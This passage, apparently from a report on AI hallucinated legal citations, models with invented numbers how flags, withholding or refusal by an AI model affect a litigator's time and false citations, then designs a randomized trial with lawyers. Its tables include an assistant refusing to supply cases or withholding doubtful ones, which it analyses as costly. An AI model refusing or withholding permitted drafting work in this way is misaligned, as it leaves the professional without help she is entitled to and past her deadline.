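These invented numbers illustrate how a signal affects the litigator's brief. Suppose four of her six citations each have a 95% chance of being right, the other two each have a 50% chance, and errors are independent. A check takes 8 minutes and always exposes a false case, which she then deletes. Finding a reliable case from scratch takes 25 minutes.

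If she checks nothing, the expected number of false citations is 4 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.50 = 1.2.

| What happens | Minutes | False citations left, on average | Chance that at least one is left | Correct cases discarded, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She files all six unchecked | 0 | 1.2 | 80% | 0 |
| She checks all six | 48 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| The assistant flags the weak two and she checks those | 16 | 0.2 | 19% | 0 |
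| The assistant withholds the weak two and she finds two others | 50 | 0.2 | 19% | 1 |
| The assistant refuses and she finds six cases | 150 | 0 | 0% | 4.8 |

If the assistant refused to supply any of the six cases, she would finish half an hour past the deadline. If it withheld only the two weak ones, she could meet the deadline, but she would spend 50 minutes replacing them, when checking them would have taken 16. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of flags, because a check can leave her with fewer than six cases. On average, one of the two flagged cases is false, and replacing it would bring the total time with flags to 41 minutes.

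The table also shows how flags could make a careful lawyer's brief worse when she has enough time. She can check all six cases, and her duty to the court requires it. If she checks only two because of the flags, she saves 32 minutes but files 0.2 more false citations on average. That is worthwhile only if a false citation does less harm than losing 160 minutes, and the sanctions in earlier cases suggest that it does much more.

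She can't check every citation in a longer brief. Suppose it has 30 in the same proportions, with 20 strong and 10 weak, and six of the 30 are false on average. Checking them all would take four hours, so in two hours she can check 15. If she picks those at random, three false citations remain on average. If she uses flags to check the 10 weak ones first and then checks five others, an average of 0.75 remain.

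Real flags miss errors, and real users ignore flags. The next table returns to the six citations and shows what happens in each case.

| Flags | What she does | Minutes | False citations left, on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak citations | Checks both | 16 | 0.2 | 19% |
| Only one weak citation | Checks it | 8 | 0.7 | 59% |
| Both weak citations | Checks one and ignores the other | 8 | 0.7 | 59% |
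| Only one weak citation | Checks it half the time | 4 | 0.95 | 69% |

If *r* is the share of weak citations that the assistant flags and *u* is the share of flags she acts on, then:

false citations left = 1.2 − *r* × *u*

minutes spent = 16 × *r* × *u*

A false citation does the same damage whether the assistant fails to flag it or the professional ignores the flag, but a model-only benchmark can detect only the first failure. The share of false citations removed is the share the assistant flags multiplied by the share of flags the professional acts on. If she ignores half of the flags, improving the detector from 50% to 100% raises the share removed from 25% to 50%, which is half the gain she would get by acting on every flag.

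Other signals change different parts of the calculation. If displaying the relevant passage cuts each check from 8 minutes to 4, she can check all six citations in 24 minutes and needs no flags. If the assistant leaves two placeholders and she ignores one, the brief has a visible gap but no extra false citation. If checks expose only 80% of false citations, checking all six leaves an expected 0.24 false citations, slightly more than the first table shows for checking only the two flagged ones.

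### An experiment with lawyers and a deadline

Measuring *u* requires real users, and its value probably differs between the five views. None of the experiments described so far compared all five views or had lawyers check citations under a deadline, but a trial could do both.

The participants should be practising litigators, with equal shares of junior and senior lawyers in each group. Each lawyer would receive a case file and an AI-drafted brief with 20 citations, and would have two hours to finish the argument and file the brief. Checking all 20 citations at 8 minutes each would take 160 minutes, which is more than the time allowed. Everyone would have Westlaw or Lexis, as they would at work.

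Most of the briefs would have two bad citations out of 20. One would be an invented case. The other, like *Blackwell*, would be a real decision cited for a rule it doesn't contain, an error that a quick lookup wouldn't expose. Some briefs should have no bad citations, so the trial can measure how much time and how many good cases the signals waste. The researchers should also use several different briefs, in case the error in one is unusually easy to spot.

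The researchers would assign each lawyer at random to one of five groups.

| View | What the lawyer would receive |
|---|---|
| Checking is the professional's job | The full draft and a standing notice that AI can make mistakes |
| Withhold | The draft without the doubtful cases, a note saying how many are missing, and search terms |
| State confidence | The full draft with a percentage for each citation |
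| Supply sources and steps | The full draft with a passage from each opinion where available, and checking steps where not |
| Change the document | The full draft with "[VERIFY]" on each doubtful citation |

Every group that needs a detector to pick out doubtful citations should use the same one. Otherwise, one view might look better only because its group had better information. The detector should make its usual misses and false alarms, because in the puzzle experiment, hedges placed using the correct answers did much better than hedges a model placed itself.

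The deadline has to matter to the lawyers, so the filing system should close after two hours, and part of each lawyer's fee should depend on filing a complete and accurate brief on time. The researchers shouldn't advertise the study as being about AI errors, because volunteers would then check more than usual. They could describe it as a study of drafting with AI and explain the full purpose afterwards.

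After filing, a second lawyer would play local counsel and receive only the document, with 15 minutes to approve it. This would test whether marks inside a brief are still there when it is passed on and whether the next reader acts on them.

The main outcome should be the number of bad citations left in the brief that the first lawyer files. The researchers should also record missed deadlines, the other three measures, and the quality of the argument, as judged by lawyers who don't know which group produced it. They could use database logs to see which opinions each lawyer opened and whether flags made lawyers neglect the unflagged citations, the main risk of flagging.

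The trial would need to be larger than most of the studies of professionals described so far. Suppose lawyers without signals leave in an average of one of the two bad citations, and a good signal reduces that to 0.6. Each group would need about 65 lawyers who receive a brief with errors, or 325 in all, to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference after allowing for four comparisons with the first group. The trials of physicians with ChatGPT had 44 and 72 participants. The estimate assumes that a lawyer who catches one error is no more likely to catch the other, so the real number is probably higher.

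Testing a second group of lawyers with five hours instead of two would show whether the best signal depends on the deadline, though it would double the cost. If lawyers without signals left many errors in two hours but few in five, the first view would hold only for people with time to check. If they left many errors under both deadlines, extra time would not be enough, and the developer would have a stronger reason to add a signal for everyone.
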